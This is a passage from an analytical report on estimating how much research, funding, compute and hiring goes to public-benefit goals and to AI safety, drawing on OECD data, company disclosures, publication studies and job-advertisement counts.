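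The judgements came from a 2021 OECD survey of 3,091 researchers, which asked which goal their work was most relevant to and let them answer "none". The OECD's *Science and new technology development for energy and the environment* matched 2,014 of the researchers to their publication records and collected 11,719 of their papers from 2000 to 2021. It labelled each paper with the goal its author had chosen in the survey, then trained SciBERT, the language model that CSET also used to identify AI papers, to predict the goal from a paper's text.

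These labels are rough because all of a researcher's papers, about six on average, got the same label. If someone had moved from crop genetics to cancer, their papers on both subjects would be labeled the same way. The OECD's description of the method gives no precision or recall. Even good scores would show only that the model can predict researchers' answers, and researchers have reasons to see their own work as useful.

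This kind of sorting is also hard for people who judge others' projects. The OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation* describes a Norwegian exercise in which two or three officials labelled each of 559 funded projects by its effects on the environment. For about 20% of the projects, two officials strongly disagreed on at least one category.

For each document, the OECD's model assigns a probability to every goal and to "none", and these add up to 100%. The OECD divides a grant's money in the same proportions to avoid counting it twice. If the model assigns a $1 million grant 60% for health, 30% for industry and 10% for none, the grant adds $600,000 to the health total.

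But the 60% is the model's estimate of how likely the researcher was to choose health. It could mean that the project serves both health and industry, or only that the description is hard to classify. The survey asked researchers for a single goal, so none of the training labels record a project as serving two. The OECD reports that 26% of the money in mainly health-related grants is relevant to other goals, but some of that share could reflect the model's uncertainty.

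The OECD applied the model to the world's scientific publications from 2022, and the model labelled 94% of them as relevant to at least one goal. That is close to the 92% of survey respondents who named a goal, as expected from a model trained on their answers. Energy and the environment accounted for about 28% of publications.

The OECD also applied the model to Fundstat, its database of publicly funded projects, which then covered 19 countries and several EU programmes. Economic prosperity goals received the most money from 2015 to 2023. Health came second, with just under twice as much as energy and the environment combined. In 2023, energy and the environment received about 20% of the funding, or nearly $40 billion. The same chapter's summary gives this figure as nearly $200 billion, but that looks like the total for all goals, since $40 billion is 20% of it.

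Counting by the funder's main purpose gives a much lower figure. In 2023 the median OECD country devoted less than 7% of its research budget to energy or the environment. Part of the gap arises because budget statisticians classify research by intent, while the OECD's model classifies it by relevance. The statisticians count a defence ministry's battery research as defence, for example, but the model may assign much of it to energy. This may not explain the whole threefold difference, because the two figures are also calculated on different bases. Fundstat held projects worth only 58% of the countries' research budgets in 2021, and the 7% is a median across countries.

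These results cover research in every field. The OECD has also used Fundstat to find AI projects, so it could apply the model to those projects alone and estimate how public AI funding divides among the goals.

### Estimates for AI research

*Artificial intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals*, a bibliometric study, says too few systematic studies have examined how AI research relates to the goals. One large count covers 220,000 AI articles from 2000 to 2020 in IEEE Xplore, the database of an international engineering society. About 8% to 30% of the articles discussed sustainable development, depending on the branch of engineering, according to *The disconnection between artificial intelligence engineering research and sustainable development*, a Leiden Madtrics post by the researchers who made the count.

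The papers were classified automatically from their titles, abstracts and keywords, so "discussed" may mean little more than a match in vocabulary. Computation theory, an abstract subject, was among the branches above 20%, while autonomous robots and learning systems scored much lower. Either the database applies the "computation theory" label loosely, or the classifier responds to words that theorists share with people who work on development.

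Medicine is the easiest public-benefit subject to count. ETO classes about a tenth of English-language AI research as medical, but this figure is generous because an AI article usually counts towards a subject if that subject is among its three highest-scoring ones. In the documentation for its *Research Almanac*, ETO calls this "a liberal standard" and warns that it inflates the totals for each subject.

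If ETO counted only each article's highest-scoring subject, the combined total for all subjects would fall by two-thirds. If medicine's total fell by the same proportion, its share would be between 3% and 4%. The real drop would probably be smaller, because medicine may well be the highest-scoring subject for an article on detecting tumours. ETO also has separate counts for subjects such as AI and pharmacology. An analyst who added these to the medicine count for a health total would count many articles twice.

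Other studies start from papers that already connect AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, so they can show which goals receive attention but not what share of AI research serves them. Gohr, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in sustainable development research*, reviewed 792 such articles, most of them highly cited. About half were empirical, and the team sorted 383 of these into eight groups based on the articles' vocabulary. The two largest groups dealt with vegetation (62 articles) and water (53). Health care had 49 and clean energy 42.

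Health probably ranks lower here than in the OECD's results because Gohr and colleagues searched for variations of the word "sustainability" along with terms for AI. Papers on reading brain scans, for example, seldom mention sustainability.

The search found no empirical study that applied AI to the poverty goal, and only seven reviews. Such research may still exist, because the search covered only the most cited literature and text searches give conflicting results for poverty. But a search that found 62 empirical articles on vegetation would probably have found some on poverty if it were a major topic.

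*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on "agentic" AI for social good, meaning systems that plan, coordinate or act with some independence. The researchers searched separately for each of the 17 goals so that none would be missed for lack of searching, but this means that the mix of goals partly reflects the searches. Two language models labelled the goals from titles and abstracts and agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.60).

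*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) comes closer to counting a whole field, covering nearly 50,000 robotics papers posted on arXiv from 2015 to early 2026. It used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to match the full text of each paper to the goals. Almost 30,000 matched the industry goal, either alone or together with the goal on sustainable cities.

The leading goals depend heavily on the material:

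| Study | Material | Leading goals or topics |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Publicly funded projects in all fields | Economic prosperity, then health |
| Gohr and colleagues | Highly cited articles on AI and the goals | Vegetation, then water |
| Nemkova and colleagues | Papers on agentic AI for social good | Peace, justice and strong institutions, then health |
| *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* | Robotics papers on arXiv | Industry, innovation and infrastructure |

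Health ranks near the top of two very different lists, and poverty tops neither. The industry goal accounts for a large share of robotics research, which shows that a field can have a high share of "SDG-relevant" work that is mostly ordinary engineering.

### Relevance, intent and benefit

Suppose a team wants a better way to sharpen blurred images and tests its method on chest X-rays because a large collection is free to download. Other images would have suited the team just as well. ETO would still probably count the paper under AI and medicine, and a team member who took the OECD's survey might reasonably have named health as the most relevant goal.

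Research is relevant to health if it could help, even if the researchers never thought about patients, but it is intended to improve health only if they did it for that reason. Analysts can't observe researchers' reasons, so they look for statements of them. Even Bergen's strict queries could wrongly count the X-ray paper as intended to improve health if it begins with a sentence about reducing deaths from lung disease.

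The robotics study checked the same papers for relevance to the UN Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and for stated intent. About 60% matched the goal on industry, alone or together with the goal on cities, but only about 4% gave sustainability as an explicit motive, and fewer than 0.1% mentioned the SDGs by name. The study used DeepSeek-V3 and required it to support its answers with quotations from each paper. The model's input went beyond the abstract, which helped because authors often explain their motives in the introduction.

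The study acknowledges that the model may misjudge individual papers, but argues that such errors matter little across nearly 50,000 of them. However, if the model wrongly counted even a small fraction of the other papers, those errors could account for much of a share as small as 4%. Three other models placed the category boundaries differently, but the broad pattern stayed the same.

A count of stated motives can also be too low, because engineers often don't explain why their work matters to anyone else. Most of the highly cited machine-learning papers include no such explanation.

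Neither relevance nor intent shows that the research helped anyone. Of the 112 papers on agentic AI for social good, only 28 (25%) reported any real-world use or even a small test. The others were conceptual or relied on simulations. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Nemkova and colleagues worked from titles and abstracts and could have missed trials described only in the body of a paper.

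They also found that 73% of the papers named no place where the system would operate. Among papers on institutions and social policy, 13% named one, compared with 37% to 40% of those on health or the environment. A system for allocating public housing depends on local law and politics, so it is hard to know whom it would help if its designers have no place in mind.

Even a system in daily use can do harm. The health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care was relevant to health under all of these definitions.

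People who classify research by the SDGs can reply that they never claimed to measure benefit. Aristodemou and colleagues say their results show how relevant funding is to the goals. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* states that it measures what researchers communicate and intend, and that a technical paper with no stated social motive may still lead to a breakthrough in green energy. Waiting for proof of benefit can also undercount useful research. An analyst who waited would have counted the mid-twentieth-century semiconductor research that led to silicon solar cells as serving no goal.

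This reply supports the method but limits how analysts can use the results. They can use relevance to compare one goal with another, or to see whether health's share of funding is rising. Relevance is much less useful for separating public-benefit research from everything else, because by the OECD's measure only 6% of the world's scientific publications fall outside the goals.

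## How much money and computing power goes to safety research?

Leading AI companies disclose little about how they divide their research. Anthropic has given one of the few direct figures, estimating that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026. OpenAI made a much larger promise in 2023 but reportedly never kept it. Safety receives between 0.4% and 3.3% of all spending on AI research, according to a rough calculation. It makes up a larger share of what companies publish, but they have good reasons to publish safety work more readily than work that would help their rivals.

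### What the companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 posts on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used Google's model Gemini Flash 3 to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

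Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. Finke concluded that someone who judged only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally, but also suggested that Anthropic's share may have fallen because its product teams began to post more while its safety work held steady.

The samples are small. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year, so reclassifying one post changes that year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke's 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did.

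Readers raised further problems when Finke posted the analysis on a discussion forum. One pointed out that it had missed many safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site. If 43 of the 86 posts were about safety and the other site held 40 more, including them would raise the share from 50% to 66%. The omission could also create a false decline in the share if Anthropic had gradually moved its safety posts to that site. Finke accepted the point, said a second version seemed necessary, and released the model's labels so that others could check them.

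Finke thought the analysis's biggest fault was that it counted a post on a company's website and an entry in a list of papers as one each, though they may represent very different amounts of work. He suggested using preprints instead and perhaps weighting them by the number of authors. He also recommended the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better comparison of the companies, but the index grades their safety practices and doesn't measure how much of their research goes to safety.

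Another reader argued that no public data could answer the question, because companies publish little of their research on making language models more capable. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its output. Finke replied that he would have expected successful capabilities research to appear after about six months. The reader answered that companies rarely share research that improves their leading models, but many still publish commercially useful safety work.

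The research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information from the results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

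### Companies compared with universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied a larger collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. The team used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help identify 1,178 of them, or 12.5%, as research on safety and reliability.

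The team divided each paper among institutions according to where its authors worked, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for the company. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

These shares are much higher than ETO's 2% of all AI articles, partly because the definition is broad, covering work both before and after a model's release, and the denominator includes only generative AI research. An earlier study by Delaney and co-authors (2024) covered only technical safety research done before release. Strauss and colleagues used its data to help fill gaps in their set of OpenAI and Anthropic papers, and say their results broadly confirm its findings on how company research has shifted.

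The 16% largely reflects Google's research, because Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, produced 969 of the companies' 1,527 author-adjusted papers. OpenAI produced 64 and Anthropic 62, so even if all of Anthropic's papers had been about safety, they would have contributed only four percentage points to the total.

Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Only 4% of their papers, and 6% of the universities', mentioned any of a set of risks and settings such as misinformation, medicine, finance or persuasion. The team searched titles and abstracts for listed words, so it must have missed some relevant papers. Even so, six author-adjusted company papers matched the terms for persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour.

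Even when the safety share is high, there may be little public research on the harms that a company's own products cause. Strauss and colleagues blame this gap on commercial incentives and on a tradition in the field that emphasises catastrophic risk. Companies hold the records that would show how their products affect people, but publishing evidence of harm could hurt sales or invite lawsuits.

### How selective publication raises the share

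Suppose a company completes 1,000 research projects, 60 of them about safety. It publishes half of the safety projects but only one in twenty of the others. Outsiders see 30 safety papers and 47 other papers, so safety appears to be 39% of the company's research when it is really 6%.

In general, if a company publishes a fraction *a* of its safety work and a fraction *b* of everything else:

published safety / published other work = (true safety / true other work) × (*a* / *b*)

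A mild preference for publishing safety work could explain why safety makes up a larger share of published research at companies than at universities. If both devoted 12% of their research to safety and universities published everything, companies would reach 16% by being 1.4 times as likely to publish safety work as other work.

Growing secrecy can also produce a false trend. Suppose safety stays at 6% of a company's research, and the company publishes half of its work in every area. If it then halves the publication rate for everything except safety, the safety share of its publications rises from 6% to 11%. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

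The bias can go in the opposite direction when a company suppresses safety findings. Finke had heard from safety researchers at DeepMind that they struggled to get resources or permission to publish. But companies probably withhold more of their research on making models more capable, because rivals could use that most directly.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because the pledge didn't cover compute secured later, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year and it set aside a fifth of its original capacity throughout, alignment would get 20% of the company's compute in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth, and about 5% over the whole period.

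The pledge also referred to all of OpenAI's compute, including what it used to serve customers. Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. A fifth of all its compute that year would have been about 27% of its research compute.

OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, after both its leaders left. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its compute had never come close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Safety research continued in other parts of the company, so the team's allocation doesn't show how much compute OpenAI gave to safety overall.

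### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its research and development compute during July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate excludes compute used for other purposes. Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels, so it depends on how Anthropic's staff or systems described each job.

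One week may also be unrepresentative, because a company's largest training runs start and stop. If safety research used 6 units of compute and other research used 94, safety's share would be 6%. If a training run using 44 of the 94 units then ended, safety's share would rise to nearly 11%, even though safety research hadn't changed.

Since safety research usually needs relatively little compute, its share of researchers' work may well be higher than 6%. Anthropic's disclosure includes a similar gap for AI-driven research, which used about 12% of the company's research compute in that July week, although Claude led about a quarter of its research work in August. The two figures use different measures and dates, but a type of work's share of compute can clearly be very different from its share of effort.

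Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Total compute is easier to verify than the share used for safety research. An auditor can check how many chips a company ran and for how long, but must understand a project to decide whether it was safety research.

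Anthropic's financial records don't resolve the problem. Gan reports that the company, in its registration statement for selling shares to the public, says it manages its compute as a single pool and doesn't plan or assess each job separately. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. That duty doesn't require any particular amount of safety research.

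The records allow a rough conversion into dollars. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Gan calculates from the registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in that period. The rest, at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

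If research took 73% of the $8.945 billion and safety took 6% of research compute, Anthropic spent about $390 million on safety compute in six months. If free users and other internal work left 50% for research, it spent about $270 million. Safety would be between 3% and 4.4% of the company's total compute, far below the 25% that the AI Futures Project suggests as a legal minimum.

These percentages will soon represent much larger sums. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so each percentage point is about $8 billion. Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies coordinate to slow AI development. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company.

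### A rough estimate for the whole field

Anthropic's 6% doesn't necessarily hold for the rest of the world. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Together with Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs within Google and Meta, it probably used less than half. If all five devoted between 3% and 4.4% of their compute to safety and nobody else devoted any, at most about 2% of the world's AI compute would go to safety.

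Philanthropies and governments also pay for safety research at universities, non-profit organisations and public institutes. In 2023, the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. An institute's budget may also pay for testing companies' models and advising ministers, so it is an imperfect measure of its research. The calculation below assumes that all these outside funders together spend between $200 million and $1 billion a year, which is a guess and a deliberately wide range.

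The estimate of total AI research spending starts from OECD and European Commission figures by Fonteneau and colleagues. Their 2023 figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada add up to about €141 billion, or roughly $150 billion. That was probably too high for those economies in 2023, but it leaves out China and the rapid growth since then. The high case for safety's share uses $150 billion as the world total, and the low case uses $300 billion.

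| Yearly amounts, at the rate of early 2026 | Low case | High case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense | $17.9 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Portion that goes to research | 50% | 73% |
| Safety's share of that research | 6% | 6% |
| **Anthropic's safety compute** | **$0.5 billion** | **$0.8 billion** |
| Research compute at OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta combined | 4 × Anthropic's | 4 × Anthropic's |
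| Safety's share of that research | 1% | 6% |
| **Their safety compute** | **$0.4 billion** | **$3.1 billion** |
| **Philanthropies and public institutes** | **$0.2 billion** | **$1.0 billion** |
| Total for safety | $1.1 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All AI research and development | $300 billion | $150 billion |
| Safety's share | 0.4% | 3.3% |

Of the unknown parts of the safety total, the other four companies' safety share affects the result most. In the high case, lowering that share from 6% to 1% would cut the result from 3.3% to 1.5%, while lowering outside funding from $1 billion to $200 million would cut it only to 2.7%. Doubling the estimate of world research spending would cut the result to 1.6%, so better figures for that spending would help about as much as disclosures from the four companies.

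Both cases leave out pay for companies' safety researchers, safety work at smaller companies and university safety research funded by ordinary science grants. Adding $1 billion for these would raise the high case to 3.9%. That is still far below the third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues demanded, though their demand covers a wider range of work.

The share again depends on the denominator. In this calculation, the five companies' safety compute is 2% of their research compute in the low case and 6% in the high case. A company could truthfully quote either figure, while a critic using a different denominator could quote 0.4%.

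### When product work counts as safety

A company can raise its safety share by changing what it counts as safety, without reallocating any computing power. The temptation is greatest for safety work that also has commercial benefits. Training a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests can make it safer, and also makes it a better product. Strauss and colleagues observe that applied alignment research helped bring both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to prominence.

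The share of compute counted as safety research could depend a lot on how the work is labeled. A proposal by Dean and Larsen describes an imaginary company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for research with minimal effects on capabilities, and another 4% for classifiers that monitor for misuse by customers. The rest is used to serve customers or is idle.

If all of the non-capabilities research is about safety, safety's share of research is 4/68, or about 6%. If the company also counts the misuse classifiers and a tenth of its capabilities research as safety research, the share rises to 14.4/72, or 20%. Even 6% could be too high, because non-capabilities research can include ordinary product development.

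Relabelling of this kind needn't involve lying, because colleagues can sincerely disagree about whether reducing a model's factual errors is safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield therefore want a definition of capabilities work that still works if companies adjust or reframe their projects to escape it. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety.

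Companies can also have reasons to report a low figure for safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's registration statement plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety, because the company wants investors to see a normal business. A company might therefore emphasise its safety work to regulators and its product work to shareholders, even when describing the same projects.

Current rules largely let companies decide how much computing power to devote to safety research. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and accept independent audits of their controls. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

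Dean and Larsen want companies to log every computing job with its owner, code and data, so that an auditor can check the labels. Companies would publish the results first under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties for misreporting. They would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

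A random sample of 30 projects could catch widespread relabelling. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities really went to capabilities, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). But readers would have to recognise it from the company's own description. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the share their hypothetical company uses for non-capabilities research.

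If auditors can't tell the categories apart, Westover and Sheffield suggest a simpler rule that counts narrow safety work as capabilities instead of exempting it. Companies would then gain nothing by relabelling, but the disclosures would no longer show a separate share for safety.

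## What do job advertisements and head counts show?

Job advertisements are public even when AI companies don't disclose how they divide their computing power. Most counts find that between 0.5% and 2% of advertisements for AI jobs mention ethics, governance, responsible AI or something similar, though one broader count implies more than 10%. A columnist's rough count put safety staff at 3.4% of employees at four leading AI companies. None of these figures is a share of AI research, because most AI jobs involve using AI rather than researching it, and many people at AI companies aren't researchers.

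### How an advertisement becomes an AI job

Many of the figures come from Lightcast, a labour-market data company formerly called Burning Glass. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024), Lightcast gathers advertisements from thousands of online job boards, records the employer, job title, industry and location, and extracts the skills listed in each one.

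Employers often post the same vacancy on several sites, so anyone who merges job boards has to remove duplicates, usually by comparing the employer, title, place and wording. This method may count five vacancies when a company wants one engineer in any of five cities, or only one when it wants five engineers for the same role in one city.

To pick out AI jobs, the Atlanta Fed counted any advertisement that listed at least one of 173 AI skills. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) uses the same rule and notes that Lightcast updates its list of skills every year. The list now includes Microsoft Copilot, an assistant for office work, so an advertisement for an office manager who can use it counts as much as one for a scientist who designs neural networks.

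The lists of AI skills have changed a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) studied American vacancies from 2010 to 2018 to see whether workplaces that adopt AI cut their other hiring. *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Alekseeva and colleagues) covered 2010 to 2019 and looked at which occupations and firms wanted AI skills and what they paid. Both periods ended before ChatGPT came out in 2022, so neither study could have searched for the chatbot skills employers now request. *Emerging skills in AI jobs* (Magrini, 2026) used a Lightcast list of more than 400 skills in ten groups.

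In 2025, 2.56% of American job advertisements asked for an AI skill, according to the newest count, from Stanford HAI. California had 170,881 of these advertisements, or 17.18% of the national total, which implies about 995,000 nationwide. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that the share rose 55% in a year, which implies about 1.65% for 2024. But Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025) had put the 2024 share at 1.8%, so comparing the two editions' headline figures gives growth of only 42%.

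### Sorting the jobs

Analysts can sort AI jobs by employer, industry or duties. Stanford HAI sorts by industry and finds the highest rate in the information sector, where employers ask for AI skills in 13.2% of job advertisements. The rate is 5.3% in finance, 2.4% in education and 1.7% in public administration. These are percentages of each sector's own advertisements, so they don't show how AI jobs are divided among sectors.

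The industry codes are also too broad to show the purpose of the work. Missile makers and washing machine makers both fall under manufacturing. A firm that writes software for the army may fall under professional services, along with accountants and architects.

Sorting advertisements by duties matters most when measuring research. Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* found that specialised AI occupations accounted for only 7% of AI-related hiring in early 2026, and existing occupations for the other 93%. If the same split held for the 995,000 American advertisements of 2025, about 70,000 were for AI specialists, and many of those specialists would build products rather than do research.

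A job advertisement that mentions AI may not be for a job building it. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, examined the words around AI terms in several hundred thousand advertisements to separate employers who wanted someone to build AI from those who only mentioned it. A study of AI research would also need to separate research jobs from other jobs building AI.

### Advertisements that mention ethics or safety

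Several teams have measured how many AI job advertisements ask for skills in responsible AI, ethics or governance. Their results depend heavily on what they searched for.

*Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings* (Bittle) found phrases such as "responsible AI" in 0.47% of 113,568 AI advertisements in Lightcast's American data, or about 530. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) used a longer list of phrases that included "AI governance" and "AI safety", and found an average of 0.9% across 22 countries and 1% in the United States. China was not among the 22 because Indeed doesn't operate there.

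Stanford HAI reports that skills in "AI ethics, governance, and regulations" appeared in 0.05% of all American job advertisements in 2025. Since 2.56% of advertisements asked for any AI skill, that is about 2% of AI advertisements, or roughly 19,000.

Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) found a far larger number in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*. They studied more than four million advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023, also from Lightcast, and found that employers sought over 100,000 people a year with skills in AI ethics or governance. The advertisements averaged about 670,000 a year, so the share would be around 15%, or 10% if AI advertising had reached a million a year by 2023.

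| Count | What it looks for | Share of AI advertisements |
|---|---|---:|
| Bittle, United States | A few phrases such as "ethical AI" | 0.47% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab, 22 countries | A longer list of phrases | 0.9% |
| Stanford HAI, United States, 2025 | A group of ethics and governance skills | About 2% |
| Wiese and colleagues, 2018–2023 | Competencies in ethics or governance | Roughly 10–15% |

Three of the four counts use Lightcast data, so the choice of supplier can't explain the range. The different years may explain some of it, but the highest figure most likely comes from counting more skills as part of ethics and governance.

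All four counts mostly capture something other than safety research. In Indeed's American data, legal jobs had the highest rate of mentioning "responsible AI", at 3.5% of AI advertisements, followed by banking and finance and by research and development, both at 2.3%. A bank may want a lawyer who can check that its lending software obeys the law, which isn't research. The research and development figure comes closest to a safety share of research vacancies, but it covers every kind of "responsible AI" and includes any advertisement that mentions the phrase.

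A company could also raise its own count by adding "we are committed to responsible AI" to every advertisement, including those for salespeople. Indeed Hiring Lab suspects that reputation plays a part, since countries with stricter AI laws did not have higher rates. It found similar patterns in job titles, where slogans are less likely to appear. The count may also miss an advertisement for someone to study the inner workings of a language model because it contains none of the listed phrases, although most of the studies of papers would count that work as safety research.

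### Openings at the leading AI companies

For the Epoch AI analysis *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the companies' hiring pages in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share for sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings in all, about 50 of them in research.

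Denain and Hutcheson don't give a safety share, which would depend heavily on which openings were counted in the total. If five of OpenAI's 50 research openings were for safety, safety would be 10% of its research openings but 0.7% of all its openings.

Other trackers count safety openings without counting the rest of AI. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* used three years of advertisements from a board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that selects jobs it considers valuable. The advertisements are a good source on the skills that safety employers want, but because of this selection they can't be used to measure safety's share of AI jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* avoids hand selection by taking 69 openings directly from safety organisations' hiring systems. It keeps Anthropic separate because most of Anthropic's openings aren't for safety work.

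Anyone could measure the safety share of research openings by saving every advertisement from the main developers on the same day. Two people would then read the duties and mark which jobs are research and which of those are safety. If a company had only 50 research openings, reclassifying one would change its safety share by two percentage points, so the count would have to run for months and include each opening once.

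Job advertisements leave out some jobs. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, employers often say they want people with decades of experience but may not advertise those posts publicly. If safety teams recruit more of their staff through personal contacts than sales teams do, advertisements will understate safety's share.

### Defence and public-benefit jobs

None of these vacancy studies measures what share of AI research jobs are in defence. Denain and Hutcheson come closest for the leading companies. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic each had ten openings for people to sell to governments, including one at OpenAI and two at Anthropic specifically for national security. These openings are evidence that the companies want military customers, but the jobs involve selling existing AI rather than doing research.

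gentic.news' *AI Jobs Radar* (2026) counted 166 new advertisements in June 2026 at Anduril, an American weapons maker. That was 7% of the 2,384 new advertisements at the 97 companies it follows. The 7% depends on which companies the site chose to follow, and adding two more weapons makers could easily double it. It also covers whatever jobs the site lists for Anduril, whether or not they involve research.

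An analyst could make a better estimate by taking AI research vacancies from a broad dataset such as Lightcast's and matching the employers to a list of defence agencies and contractors. Garcia and Katirai did something similar for conference sponsors. Many contractors also have civilian businesses, so the analyst would search each advertisement for military duties or a required security clearance. A clearance alone doesn't show that a job is military, because some civilian government jobs need one too. This method would miss a university post that a defence grant pays for, unless the advertisement named the grant.

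Secrecy would make the military share look smaller than it is. Armed forces can give research posts to serving officers without advertising them, and contractors may describe secret work vaguely. If 10% of AI research jobs were military, and employers advertised half of those but 90% of the civilian ones, military jobs would make up only 5.8% of the advertisements (5 out of 86).

Analysts could find public-benefit jobs in much the same way, by looking for research duties at hospitals, schools, charities and environmental agencies. Jobs at companies would be harder to sort. In March, for example, OpenAI had three openings for work on health products, which may help patients but which the company also intends to sell.

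### Counting safety researchers

Job advertisements show whom employers want to hire. To find out how many people already work on safety, analysts list the organisations in the field and estimate the staff of each. They usually count full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated that the field had about 400 people in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. A September 2025 update raised the estimate to about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. It listed 70 technical organisations, two of which had closed, and 45 others. The staff numbers were ultimately intuitive guesses, informed by team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and each organisation's published work.

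The total of 1,100 is too high for a count of researchers because its non-technical half includes 50 people at the European Union's AI Office, which enforces regulation, and 20 at the campaign group PauseAI. The figure of 600 for technical research is probably too low. It covers only organisations that focus on safety or contribute significantly to it, so it leaves out university researchers who do safety work in ordinary computer science departments. Readers also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and a member of one Californian research centre, listed with 10 people, put the real number there at about 18.

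Other errors made the count too high. One organisation appeared twice in the technical list, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. A Cambridge centre was listed with 25 people, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

The update also estimated that the number of technical safety staff had grown by 21% a year since 2010. This is probably too low, because the calculation used each organisation's 2025 head count for every year since it was founded. For example, the data show 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals would probably give too high a growth rate, because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

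Neither count gives a share of AI researchers, because neither is divided by their total number. There is no agreed list of AI researchers, for much the same reasons that there is no agreed list of AI papers. A count of 600 would be 2% of 30,000 researchers but 0.2% of 300,000.

The companies' own staff are an easier denominator to use. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what she called "a rough estimate" of safety staffing. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her result as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

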